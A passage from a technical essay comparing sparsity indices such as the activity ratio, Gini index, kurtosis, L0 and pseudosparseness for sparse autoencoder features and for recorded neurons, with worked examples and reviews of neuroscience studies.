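| Kurtosis | 95 | 95 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.909 | 0.810 |
| Gini index | 0.990 | 0.493 |
| Effective number of tokens | 100 | 392 |
| Tokens needed for 75% of activity | 75 | 5,025 |
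| Tokens needed for 95% of activity | 95 | 9,005 |

The background makes a rare feature appear to fire constantly when measured by the count above zero. The activity ratio changes much less because it depends on squares. The background supplies 990 of the 1,990 units of activity, or about half, but only 99 of the 10,099 units of squared activity, or about 1%. The Gini index and the 75% and 95% counts use the plain sum, so the background affects them strongly.

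These differences can reverse a ranking. An on/off feature that fires on 10% of tokens has an activity ratio of 0.10 and a Gini index of 0.90, while the feature with the background has an activity ratio of 0.039 and a Gini index of 0.493. The feature with the background is therefore sparser by activity ratio but much less sparse by Gini index. The activity ratio is the better guide to where a feature fires strongly, and the Gini index is the better guide to how its total activity spreads over the corpus.

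Kurtosis doesn't change at all, because subtracting the mean removes any constant. That looks like an advantage here, but it has an odd consequence for dense features. For any feature that alternates between two values, with the higher one on a fraction $p$ of tokens,

$$K = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6,$$

which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A feature that fires on 99% of tokens therefore has the same kurtosis as one that fires on 1%. Kurtosis also depends heavily on single outliers. If one of the 100 activations in the first column were 100 instead of 10, kurtosis would rise from 95 to about 2,570, while the activity ratio would fall only from 0.010 to 0.006. It is better suited to codes whose values spread on both sides of zero, and SAE activations do not.

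### Rows need decoder norms

Feature $i$ adds a vector of length $r_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ to the reconstruction, where $r_i$ is the feature's activation and $\lVert d_i\rVert$ is the norm of its decoder direction. The activation alone doesn't give the size of this contribution, because the activation depends on how the SAE scales the feature.

Multiplying activations by their decoder norms doesn't change any of the indices above for a column, because every entry belongs to the same feature and is scaled by the same factor. It can change them for a row, where each entry belongs to a different feature. Suppose two features are active on a token, with activations of 4 and 1 and decoder norms of 1 and 4. Using the raw activations, the first feature has a dominance of 80% and the effective number is 1.47. But both features add a vector of length 4, so the dominance should be 50% and the effective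 number 2.

Row indices should therefore use $r_i\lVert d_i\rVert$. Many SAEs make this unnecessary by fixing every decoder direction at unit length. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), for example, rescale the directions after every training step in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Zhang and Wang define both dominance and the 75% and 95% counts on raw activations, so unless the decoder norms are equal, the values depend on how each SAE scales its features. L0 is unaffected by this scaling because it only counts nonzero activations.

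Neuroscientists have no decoder norms, so they need another way to put neurons on a common scale. Berkes and colleagues divided each neuron's firing rate by the square root of its mean squared rate over time before they computed population sparseness. The same scaling would distort the population sparseness of a dictionary, because its features' firing frequencies differ by orders of magnitude. An on/off feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens would get a value of $1/\sqrt p$ whenever it was on. That value is 100 for a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens and 3.2 for one that fires on 10%, so the rarest active feature would tend to dominate every row.

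### Hurley and Rickard's criteria

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2009), Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard set out six properties that a sparsity measure should have, several of them taken from work on wealth inequality. Of the common measures they tested, only the Gini index and the pq-mean family, with $p \le 1$ and $q > 1$, met all six.

The pq-mean is the negative of one kind of average divided by another. With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, it is minus the mean divided by the root mean square, or $-\sqrt a$. The activity ratio $a$ therefore also meets all six criteria, if we treat lower values as sparser. The table below applies the criteria to the indices in this section, excluding extreme cases such as lists whose entries are all equal.

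| Criterion | Activity ratio, Gini | Hoyer; Vinje and Gallant | Effective number | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving activity from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaling: multiplying every entry by a constant changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide: adding a constant to every entry lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
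| Cloning: duplicating the whole list changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates: making one entry ever larger eventually raises sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies: adding zeros raises sparsity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood test on the list 0, 0, 10, 10. Moving 4 units from a ten to a zero makes the list more even (0, 4, 6, 10) but raises kurtosis from −2 to −1.15. Hoyer's measure and Vinje and Gallant's version fail Cloning only because their formulas adjust for $n$, which has a negligible effect for a column of 10,000 tokens.

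For rows of a dictionary, the Babies criterion is a drawback. Adding dead features to an SAE adds zeros to every row, so any index that meets the criterion gives the SAE a higher sparseness score, even though it describes each token as before. The effective number, L0 and the 75% and 95% counts don't change, as a comparison of dictionaries requires. Leaving out silent units has the opposite effect and lowers the score of an index that meets the criterion. Reilly and colleagues included only neurons that responded to sound, and they warn that their population values therefore do not describe the full population.

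The Babies criterion also matters when researchers apply an index to the features' firing frequencies, one per feature, instead of to a row or column of activations. Chaudhry and colleagues use the Gini index this way to measure how unequally firing is distributed across features. They compared a TopK SAE with their own design, which adds a squared penalty and gives each feature its own L1 penalty. Both had 4,096 features and an L0 of about 128. The Gini index was 0.903 for TopK and 0.670 for their design, in which about 3% of features were dead.

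If a share $d$ of the features is dead and the others have a Gini index of $G_{\text{live}}$, the index for the whole dictionary is

$$G = d + (1-d)\,G_{\text{live}}.$$

A dictionary in which half the features are dead and the other half fire equally often would have a Gini index of 0.5. For Chaudhry and colleagues' design, excluding the dead features changes the index only slightly, to about 0.66. In general, it is clearer to report the share of dead features separately and compute the Gini index on the rest.

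### Populations with very different firing frequencies

An average over features can hide large differences between them. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) showed this with published recordings from the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), a part of the brain involved in memory. Patients had looked at about 100 pictures of people, places and objects. The paper defines a neuron's sparsity as the share of all possible stimuli, not only those shown, to which it responds above a threshold. This corresponds to a feature's true firing frequency.

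The recordings included 1,194 units from the hippocampus, one of the four regions recorded. Most units were single neurons or pairs that the electrodes could not separate. Of the hippocampal units, 1,019 responded to no picture, 113 to one and 62 to two or more. On average, a unit responded to 0.26% of the pictures. If every unit had responded at that rate, about 3 would be expected to respond to three or more pictures, but 32 did.

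Magyar and Collins therefore assumed two groups. If a fraction $f$ of neurons respond with probability $\alpha_1$ and the rest with probability $\alpha_2$, the chance that a neuron responds to $k$ of $M$ pictures is

$$P(k) = \binom{M}{k}\left[f\,\alpha_1^k(1-\alpha_1)^{M-k} + (1-f)\,\alpha_2^k(1-\alpha_2)^{M-k}\right].$$

They chose the values of the three parameters that made the observed counts most likely. In the hippocampus, 7% of neurons responded to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responded to only 0.1%, so the overall average describes neither group. A version in which the second group never responds fitted much better than a single group but still poorly, so most of the silent neurons appear to have been rare responders whose preferred stimuli were not presented.

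The two-group model fitted the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex well but not the other two regions. In *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity*, Magyar (2015) replaced the two groups with a continuous range of response probabilities, whose density is proportional to

$$\alpha^{u-1}(1-\alpha)^{v-1}.$$

This beta model has two parameters instead of three, and it fit the data acceptably in all four regions. For the hippocampus, $u$ was 0.17 and $v$ was 66 when each unit was treated as one neuron. A value of $u$ far below 1 means most neurons almost never respond, while a few respond much more often.

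The model also improves estimates for neurons that never responded. Taken alone, a neuron that is silent for 97 pictures could have a response probability as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With the beta model, the expected probability for a neuron that responded $c$ times is

$$\frac{u+c}{u+v+M},$$

which comes to about 0.1% for a silent neuron in the hippocampus. The other neurons supply the missing information, because they show how common each frequency is.

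Researchers could fit the same model to the firing counts of a dictionary's features if they changed it to account for dependence between tokens from the same document. The model assumes independent stimuli, so the estimates would otherwise look too certain. It would also need a group with a frequency of exactly zero, because a dictionary may contain features that no input can activate.

### When weak firing dominates the activity ratio

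Magyar and Collins's frequencies of 0.1% and 2.6% look incompatible with an earlier result from monkeys, in which hippocampal cells had an average activity ratio of 0.34. The species and the type of cell differ, but Magyar and Collins show that the choice of index alone could produce a gap that large.

They imagine a neuron that responds strongly to a small fraction $\alpha$ of stimuli, with mean $r_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. To all other stimuli it responds weakly but not at zero, with mean $r_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Its activity ratio is

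$$a = \frac{\left[(1-\alpha)r_0+\alpha r_1\right]^2}{(1-\alpha)(r_0^2+\sigma_0^2)+\alpha(r_1^2+\sigma_1^2)}.$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, the terms for the strong responses disappear, and the ratio approaches

$$a \approx \frac{1}{1+\sigma_0^2/r_0^2}.$$

The activity ratio depends only on how much the weak responses vary relative to their mean. If their standard deviation is 1.5 times their mean, the ratio is about 0.31, however selective the strong responses are.

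The feature with the faint background shows how misleading this can be. It fires at 10 on target and at 0.1 everywhere else. If we make the strong response rarer and leave both strengths alone, the activity ratio rises:

| Share of tokens with the strong response | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.01% | 0.51 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 |

The feature appears denser as its strong response becomes more selective. Counting activations above zero does not help, since the result is 100% in every row of the table.

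The effect requires strong responses to be rarer than Magyar and Collins suggest. They say that $\alpha$ must be much smaller than $r_0/r_1$, but the strong responses enter the denominator as squares, so $\alpha$ must be much smaller than $(r_0/r_1)^2$. With strengths of 0.1 and 10, $\alpha$ must be far below 0.01%, rather than far below 1%. This is why the activity ratio was still only 0.039 when the strong response occurred on 1% of tokens.

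The problem also affects most SAEs less than it affects neurons. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs set most feature activations to exactly zero, and the activity ratio can't exceed the share of tokens on which a feature is above zero. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens has an activity ratio of at most 0.002, whatever its activation values. The counterexample therefore applies mainly to features that fire often and weakly, which are more likely in ReLU SAEs and among dense features.

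Weak firing is not always noise, either. Berkes and colleagues accept that adding a constant to every firing rate changes their index, because arguments for sparse codes in the brain rest partly on the energy that all firing uses. In an SAE, even a faint activation contributes to the reconstruction, so an index that ignores a feature's slight activity on every token leaves out part of what the feature does.

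The alternative, a threshold above the weak responses, makes sense only when strong and weak responses are clearly separate, as Magyar and Collins point out. They describe interneurons, a type of neuron that fires at a high rate most of the time. If the threshold is five standard deviations above the normal rate, an interneuron will rarely cross it and will look extremely sparse, even though it is almost always active. For an SAE feature, a histogram of its nonzero activations will show whether there is a gap in which to put a threshold. If there is no gap, the count above any threshold depends mostly on where the researcher put it.

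Part of the disagreement over the monkey data also comes from averaging. Magyar and Collins cite another study of human neurons in which the most common activity ratios were below 0.1, with a second peak near 1 for probable interneurons. The average in such a population could be about 0.3 even if almost no neuron had a ratio near 0.3. This is a reason to publish the distribution of activity ratios, or of any other index used.

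The table below matches common questions about a dictionary to an index. Row indices other than L0 use activations multiplied by decoder norm.

| Question | Index | Apply to |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a feature fire? | Firing frequency, with the threshold stated | Column |
| Is a feature's strong activity limited to a few tokens? | Activity ratio on a logarithmic axis, next to firing frequency | Column |
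| Does a feature respond strongly to something rare, above a weak background? | Frequency above a threshold placed in a gap in its histogram | Column |
| How does a feature's total activity spread over the corpus? | Gini index | Column |
| How many features are active on a token? | L0 | Row |
| How many features does a reader need to see to cover most of a token's activity? | 75% and 95% counts | Row |
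| How concentrated is a token's activity, compared across dictionaries of different sizes? | Effective number | Row |
| How much of a token's activity comes from one feature? | Dominance | Row |
| How do the values compare with published results on neurons? | Vinje and Gallant's version | Row or column |
| How unequally do features share the firing? | Gini index of the live features, next to the share of dead features | List of firing frequencies |
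| How often might features that were silent in the sample fire? | Beta model | Firing counts of all features |

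## Reading the two kinds of sparsity together

Reordering one feature's activations across tokens keeps the same values in its column of the activation table but can change every row, so it can change population sparseness without changing lifetime sparseness. This happens because reordering changes which features fire together. Of the ways to measure how features fire together, the spread of L0 across tokens takes the least compute.

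### How joint firing widens L0

Let $p_j$ be the firing frequency of feature $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The variance of L0 is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{L0}) = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{i \ne j}\left(p_{ij}-p_i p_j\right).$$

The first sum depends only on the firing frequencies. The second adds up the covariances, which are positive for pairs of features that fire together more often than chance and negative for pairs that fire together less often.

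Suppose 16,384 features all fire equally often and mean L0 is 64, so each feature fires on one token in 256. If the features fire independently, their covariances are zero and the variance of L0 across tokens is 64 × (1 − 1/256), or 63.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.

Now suppose the features always fire in groups of eight. Each feature's firing frequency is the same as before and mean L0 is still 64, but the standard deviation rises to about 23. About one token in 3,000 has no active features, which would practically never happen if features fired independently.

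If features fire independently, the standard deviation of L0 is at most the square root of mean L0, because the first sum can't exceed mean L0. In the BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues plotted, L0 ranged from one to more than 80. Under independent firing, at least one end of that range would be more than six standard deviations from the mean, whatever the mean was. Part of the spread came from the beginning-of-sequence token.

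The experimenter finds the total covariance by subtracting the first sum from the measured variance. This requires only the firing counts and the L0 histogram, but the total doesn't identify which features are responsible. A correlation of only 0.0004 between every pair of features would also give a standard deviation of about 23, and could arise simply because some tokens activate more features than others. The experimenter has to count how often each pair fires together to distinguish this case from tight groups. With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, whose counts fit in about half a gigabyte.

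Some joint firing reflects the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, 10,880 of the 16,384 true features belong to 128 trees, each with one root and three levels of branches below it. If a feature can fire only when its parent does, the two have a positive covariance. A child that fires on 1% of inputs and a parent that fires on 10% would fire together on 1% of inputs, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. A dictionary that recovered such features correctly would show the same dependence.

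The check doesn't work for a TopK SAE. L0 is the same on every token, so its variance is zero and the covariances must cancel the first sum exactly. With equal frequencies, this requires an average correlation of only −0.00006 between features. Features could still fire in tight groups, which only the pair counts would show. For example, if eight groups of eight features fired on each token, L0 would always be 64.

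### Two dictionaries with the same mean L0

Grouping changes the rows without changing any firing frequency. Frequencies can also differ greatly between two dictionaries whose L0 distributions look alike. For example, two dictionaries could each have 16,384 features that fire independently, with a mean L0 of 64. In one, every feature fires on 0.39% of tokens. In the other, 60 features each fire on half of all tokens, 6,384 are dead, and the other 9,940 share the remaining firings equally.

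The 60 frequent features supply 30 of the 64 active features on an average token. Nearly half of the uneven dictionary's L0 therefore comes from 0.4% of its features.

| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 64 | 64 |
| Standard deviation of L0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Mean firing frequency | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Median firing frequency | 0.39% | 0.34% |
| Dead features | 0 | 6,384 (39%) |
| Features that fire on more than 10% of tokens | 0 | 60 (0.4%) |
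| Share of all firings from those features | 0% | 47% |
| Gini index of the live features' frequencies | 0 | 0.46 |
| Active features that two random tokens share | 0.25 | 15.1 |

The first four rows show no obvious problem. The uneven dictionary even has the narrower L0 distribution, because a few very frequent features add less variance than many rare ones with the same total firing frequency. The last row is the sum of the squared firing frequencies, $\sum_j p_j^2$, so it can be computed from the firing counts alone. Two random tokens rarely share any active features in the even dictionary, but they share about 15 of 64 in the uneven one.

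A few lines are enough to report this for the uneven dictionary:

We counted feature firings on 10.24 million held-out tokens from 10,000 documents, treating any activation above zero as a firing. Every token had at least one active feature, and the mean L0 (the number of active features per token) was 64. Its standard deviation was 7.0, the same as independent firing would give. Of the 16,384 features, 6,384 never fired. Sixty fired on more than 10% of tokens and accounted for 47% of all firings. The remaining 9,940 had a median firing frequency of 0.34%. Two random tokens shared 15 active features on average.

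*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes dictionaries of this kind. In early trials with an L1 penalty, a small set of features fired on every example, leaving most of the dictionary under-used. The researchers had more success with TopK and an extra loss term to discourage dead features.

Published checks often cover only part of this. Du and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 features and 32 active per token, and they take its average firing frequency of 0.78% as confirmation that the sparsity constraint works. But the average must be 32/4,096 whenever 32 features fire on every token, so this only checks that the code runs correctly, and a dictionary whose features fire at very uneven rates would pass too. Their histogram is more informative. It has a long tail without a large mass near zero, and they found no feature that went a million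 tokens without firing.

*Beyond Token Scale* reports that, at every logged step, fewer than 0.025% of features had been silent for the last 10 million token occurrences. That result would rule out the 6,384 dead features in the example, but not the 60 frequent ones. Detecting those requires measuring the share of firings that comes from the most frequent features.

### Why lifetime sparseness is no substitute

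Making each feature selective does not by itself make the code sparse. For example, a table might have four tokens as rows and four features as columns, with each feature firing once, at strength 1. If each feature fires on a different token, every column and every row has an activity ratio of 0.25. If all four fire on the first token, the columns still have a ratio of 0.25, but the first row has a ratio of 1 and the other three rows are empty. Foldiak and Endres (2008) make the same point in *Sparse coding* with a code whose units are all perfectly correlated.

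If we count empty rows as zero, the average row ratio is 0.25 in both cases, but if we drop them, it is 0.25 in one case and 1 in the other. So a study that discards silent inputs can report a denser population code just because the same firings fell on fewer inputs.

Neuroscientists tested the relationship in 2001 on several model codes for natural images. Three measures of population sparseness agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with all of them. Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle, had high lifetime kurtosis and rather low population sparseness. The filters with the highest population sparseness came from principal components analysis, probably because the first few components capture most of the variation between images, so the same few units have large outputs on most images. Lifetime kurtosis can't detect this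 because it removes each unit's mean and scale.

Foldiak and Endres, and Berkes and colleagues, state that average lifetime and population sparseness are equal if the units are statistically independent. For graded activity, the units also need similar response distributions. Suppose half the units always respond at 1 and the other half always at 10. The units are trivially independent, and each has a lifetime activity ratio of 1. But the mean response across units is 5.5 and the mean square is 50.5, so the population activity ratio is 5.5²/50.5, or about 0.60. The population looks sparser than any single unit because the units differ in response strength.

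That could be part of the reason why population sparseness was higher than lifetime sparseness in Reilly and colleagues' mouse neurons.

In 2011, researchers examined three common assumptions: that a code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes, that it is also population-sparse, and that the brain maximizes lifetime sparseness. The first fails because doubling every response doubles the spikes without changing the lifetime sparseness index. The four-token example contradicts the second. To test the third, the researchers showed natural images to macaques and recorded from V1, V2 and V4, which are successive stages of visual processing. Lifetime sparseness did not increase across these stages. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes the same pattern and notes that the lifetime sparseness of V1 cells is moderate and varies widely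 between neighbors.

### Agreement that follows from counting

The largest direct comparison comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They showed two awake macaques 2,250 natural images, three times each, and recorded from 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other, using a protein that glows when a neuron fires. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's highest response.

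| | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that responded strongly to an average image | 6.0 of 1,225 (0.49%) | 4.1 of 982 (0.42%) |
| Images that strongly excited an average neuron | 11 of 2,250 (0.49%) | 9.3 of 2,250 (0.41%) |

Average lifetime and population sparseness must agree when each response is counted as either strong or not, because both are the number of strong responses divided by the number of neurons times the number of images. This applies to the averages behind Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of sparseness go together. For monkey A, both percentages come from about 13,500 strong responses out of 2.76 million. The same identity links mean L0 to the firing frequencies, and Foldiak and Endres had already pointed it out for on/off neurons.

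The experiment does establish that the level of strong activity is low, about 0.5%, though this figure depends on the threshold. The threshold is set relative to each neuron's own peak, so every neuron passes it at least once and none could have counted as dead.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the weaker responses matter by training a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images the animal had seen. With all responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time for monkey A and 38% for monkey B, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%. Reaching 99% of full performance took the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other. Very few responses therefore carried about half of the usable information, but the rest was spread over a large share of the population that the 0.5% figure leaves out.

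A disagreement about the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognize objects, is harder to settle. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* recounts that Franco and colleagues tested 29 neurons there with 20 images and found the same average activity ratio, 0.77, for single neurons and for the population. The neurons' response profiles were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.049. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) instead found that single neurons had very light-tailed responses, while the population's responses were heavy-tailed and therefore sparser.

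Franco and colleagues scaled every neuron to the same average firing rate before computing the population value. In the example with responses of 1 and 10, this scaling would raise the population ratio from 0.60 to 1, matching the lifetime ratio. The scaling may explain part of the disagreement.

### Development and anesthesia

Berkes and colleagues asked how sparseness changes as an animal gains visual experience. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while each watched 25 minutes of movie scenes. Lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of inactive units all fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. In a second experiment, they recorded 39 units in three rats that were shown a movie while awake and under four levels of isoflurane anesthesia. All three measures rose as the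 anesthesia deepened.

Both trends were the opposite of what they had expected from a standard sparse coding model. In that model, sparseness rose during learning and fell when they weakened the connections through which units compete.

Berkes and colleagues also measured how far the ferret neurons' joint activity departed from independence, by comparing it with a version that kept each unit's own activity but removed any dependence between units. The departure grew with age (rank correlation 0.73), and they attribute the fall in population sparseness to it. The four-token example shows how this could work, since they dropped time bins without activity. But dependence can't explain the fall in lifetime sparseness, because that measure treats each unit alone. The units must also have spread their firing over more of the movie.

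Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, dispute the conclusion about sparse coding drawn from the ferrets. In their model, each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target. When the neurons started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, all three measures of sparseness fell during training; when they started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, all three rose. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and with receptive fields that resembled those of monkey neurons. In an older sparse coding model, sparseness also rose or fell depending on the size of the initial weights. A fall in sparseness during learning therefore doesn't rule out a sparse code at the end.

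Low spike counts could be a simpler explanation for some of the increase in sparseness under anesthesia. Anesthesia lowered the rats' firing rates, and Berkes and colleagues counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins. Suppose a unit fires at random at a constant average rate throughout the movie. At 20 spikes per second, it averages half a spike per bin, and its lifetime sparseness on Vinje and Gallant's scale is 0.67. At 10 spikes per second, its lifetime sparseness is 0.80. Multiplying every count by a constant would leave the index unchanged, but a lower firing rate also produces more empty bins, which raises it.

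*Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* supports the same conclusion. It computed single-cell sparseness from each cell's mean response to each direction of movement, which averages out much of this noise. In mouse V1, isoflurane reduced direction selectivity and made the cells' activity more correlated.

The two kinds of sparseness can also rise together. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from awake macaques and extended the stimulus beyond the small region that drives each neuron directly. Both kinds of sparseness increased, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. In *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates readout of natural scenes*, recordings of up to 500 neurons showed that natural movies activated fewer neurons than control movies did, and activated them more reliably.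 The resulting code was also easier to read out.

### Which neurons the electrodes miss

All these figures depend on which neurons the researchers could record. An ordinary electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so it tends to miss quiet ones. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) write in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies* that classical recordings favored highly responsive cells.

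Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, avoided much of this bias by attaching a glass pipette to each cell, which works whether or not the cell is firing. In awake rats, half of the neurons tested did not change their firing for any sound. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of neurons fired strongly in response to a sound. Half of all spontaneous spikes came from 23 of 145 neurons.

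This resembles the uneven dictionary, in which most features are silent and a few are often active. But Hromádka and colleagues recorded the neurons one at a time, so they could not tell whether the busy ones fired together. They could estimate the average share of active neurons from the firing frequencies, but not how much that share varied from moment to moment.

Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, report much broader responses. Of 89 neurons in anesthetized ferrets, 12 responded to fewer than 5% of natural images, while half responded to more than 25%. We can't attribute the apparent fiftyfold difference between this 25% and Tang and colleagues' 0.5% to the neural codes themselves, because the species, the state of the animals, the recording method and the definition of a response all differ.

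### When the same few units are always active

Even a correct measurement of population sparseness doesn't establish whether different inputs activate different units. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, tested this with a "pseudosparseness" index. They treat the responses of all neurons to one stimulus as a vector, compute the correlation between the vectors for every pair of stimuli, and average the results. The index is 0 if each stimulus activates a random set of neurons and 1 if every stimulus produces the same pattern.

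In a constructed population of 100 neurons, the kurtosis was 1.705 at both extremes. No measure based only on the distribution of responses within a row can distinguish the two extremes.

They then reanalyzed 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex, where the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For one group of 66 neurons in V1, it was 0.782 with striped patterns and 0.778 with natural images. The neurons' average responses to the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.987, which suggests stable differences between neurons, such as in their baseline firing. In a simulation, making all baselines equal reduced the index from 0.737 to 0.328, and widening the range of stimuli reduced it further. Some of the highest values, including 0.978, came from experiments with only eight stimuli.

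The index is easy to compute for the constructed dictionaries. All four in this table have 16,384 features and a mean L0 of 64:

| Dictionary | Standard deviation of L0 | Active features two random tokens share | Pseudosparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, independent firing | 8.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Even, in groups of eight | 22.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uneven, independent firing | 7.0 | 15.1 | 0.23 |
| The same 64 features on every token | 0 | 64 | 1 |

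A report on a dictionary needs both the index and the spread of L0. The index responds to uneven frequencies, which barely change the spread of L0, but only the spread of L0 reveals the groups of eight.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno treat an index of 0 as authentic sparseness, which is too strict a standard for language. Some concepts are far more common than others, so even a perfect dictionary would have an index above 0. A high index is a reason to look at the most frequent features, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them.

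They also warn against scaling each neuron by its own average response, which pushes the index artificially close to zero. For example, dividing every live feature in the uneven dictionary by its mean activation lowers the dictionary's index among live features from 0.23 to 0. Scaling by decoder norms doesn't equalize the features in this way.

### From neurons to dictionary features

Researchers can record every feature of a dictionary on the same tokens, including features that never fire. This means they don't have to infer the population from cells that happened to be active, and they can measure the covariances that Hromádka and colleagues could not. SAE activations also have no random spiking, so empty time bins are not a problem and the same text gives the same values apart from small numerical differences. The remaining sampling error comes from the choice of text.

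The arithmetic is the same for dictionaries as for brains, so dropping empty rows, scaling each unit separately and setting thresholds relative to each unit's peak distort the sparsity figures for both. A narrow set of inputs also distorts them. In a corpus of only Python code, for example, features for code would fire on most tokens, and two random tokens would share many more of these features than in general web text.

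Uneven activity has different causes in neurons and in dictionary features. In Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno's simulation, the main cause is variation in baseline firing. Most SAEs set weak activations to exactly zero, so their dense features are a more likely source. Sparseness in animals also changes with age and anesthesia, whereas the experimenter sets a dictionary's L0 directly or through a penalty.

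Sparsity levels don't carry over from neurons to dictionary features either. On an average token, 0.39% of the even dictionary's features are active, close to the 0.5% that Tang and colleagues found in monkeys. But the first figure depends on the size of the dictionary, and the second depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active.

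## What efficient coding theory predicts about firing rates

Efficient coding theory might predict how often a dictionary's features should fire, because it derives firing rates from a goal and a penalty on activity. We can't infer this from firing rates measured in the brain. The theory's three best-known versions, published between 1961 and 1996, penalize activity in different ways and make different predictions.

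### Barlow's economy of impulses

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that relays in the sensory pathways recode their input to use fewer nerve impulses while losing little information. Common inputs would then produce few impulses, and only rare inputs would produce many.

His smallest example has two input fibers, A and B, and two output fibers, X and Y. With invented percentages, the code might look like this:

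| Input | Share of the time | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 90% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 6% | 1 | X | 1 |
| A and B | 3% | 2 | Y | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.13 to 0.11, and a receiver can still work out the input exactly. But X now fires whenever A and B differ, so neither input alone explains it, which shows that a code can use fewer impulses without having units with simple meanings.

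Barlow predicted that usual stimuli should evoke fewer impulses than unusual ones, that the code should change when the probabilities of stimuli change, and that units may respond to complex features of the input. For a dictionary, this mainly predicts that an unexpected token should activate more features, and so have a higher L0, than a predictable one. A BatchTopK SAE can show this difference because its L0 varies between tokens, whereas a TopK SAE has a fixed L0. In the BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues plotted, the fully predictable opening marker had a very low L0.

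The argument doesn't give a firing frequency. An on/off unit can carry the most information if it fires half the time, so the case for sparseness has to rest on saving impulses. Barlow also showed that a larger population can carry the same information with fewer impulses. For example, 16,384 independent features that each fire on one token in 256 can carry at most 604 bits per token in their on/off pattern, with an average of 64 active. A dictionary twice as large could carry the same amount with an average of 57 active.

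Barlow took this to its limit by imagining a million cells that together produce one impulse every tenth of a second, so that each cell fires about once a day. This resembles Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which reconstructs every input without explaining any of them. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow later described the goal as the most complete representation possible with the fewest active neurons. To derive a firing rate from this goal, we need to know how much more complete the representation must become to justify one more active neuron.

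### Olshausen and Field's objective

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field put a price on activity. Their method, sparse coding, learns a dictionary $D$ and a code $z_i$ for each input $x_i$ by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert x_i - Dz_i\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_i)\right),$$

where $R$ is usually the sum of the absolute values in the code. An SAE with an L1 penalty has essentially the same objective but computes each code in a single encoder pass. As Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) recount in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, sparse coding of natural images produced units that resembled cells in the primary visual cortex.

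The penalty $\lambda$ sets the minimum strength at which a feature fires, and the data determine how often it fires. Suppose a single feature with a unit-length direction is present at strength $s$. The best activation $z$ minimizes $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives $z=s-\lambda/2$ if $s$ exceeds $\lambda/2$ and zero otherwise. The feature therefore fires on every input where its strength exceeds $\lambda/2$, whether that is one token in ten or one in a million.

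The penalty in the objective also has a statistical interpretation as a prior on the code. With an L1 penalty and nonnegative activations, every feature has an exponential prior with the same $\lambda$, whether it represents commas or a rare disease.

Beyeler and colleagues caution that sparse activity in a brain area does not mean the area uses sparse coding. The same caution applies to a dictionary, because a low L0 may reflect only the penalty or the value of $k$ that the experimenter chose.

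### Information per unit of energy

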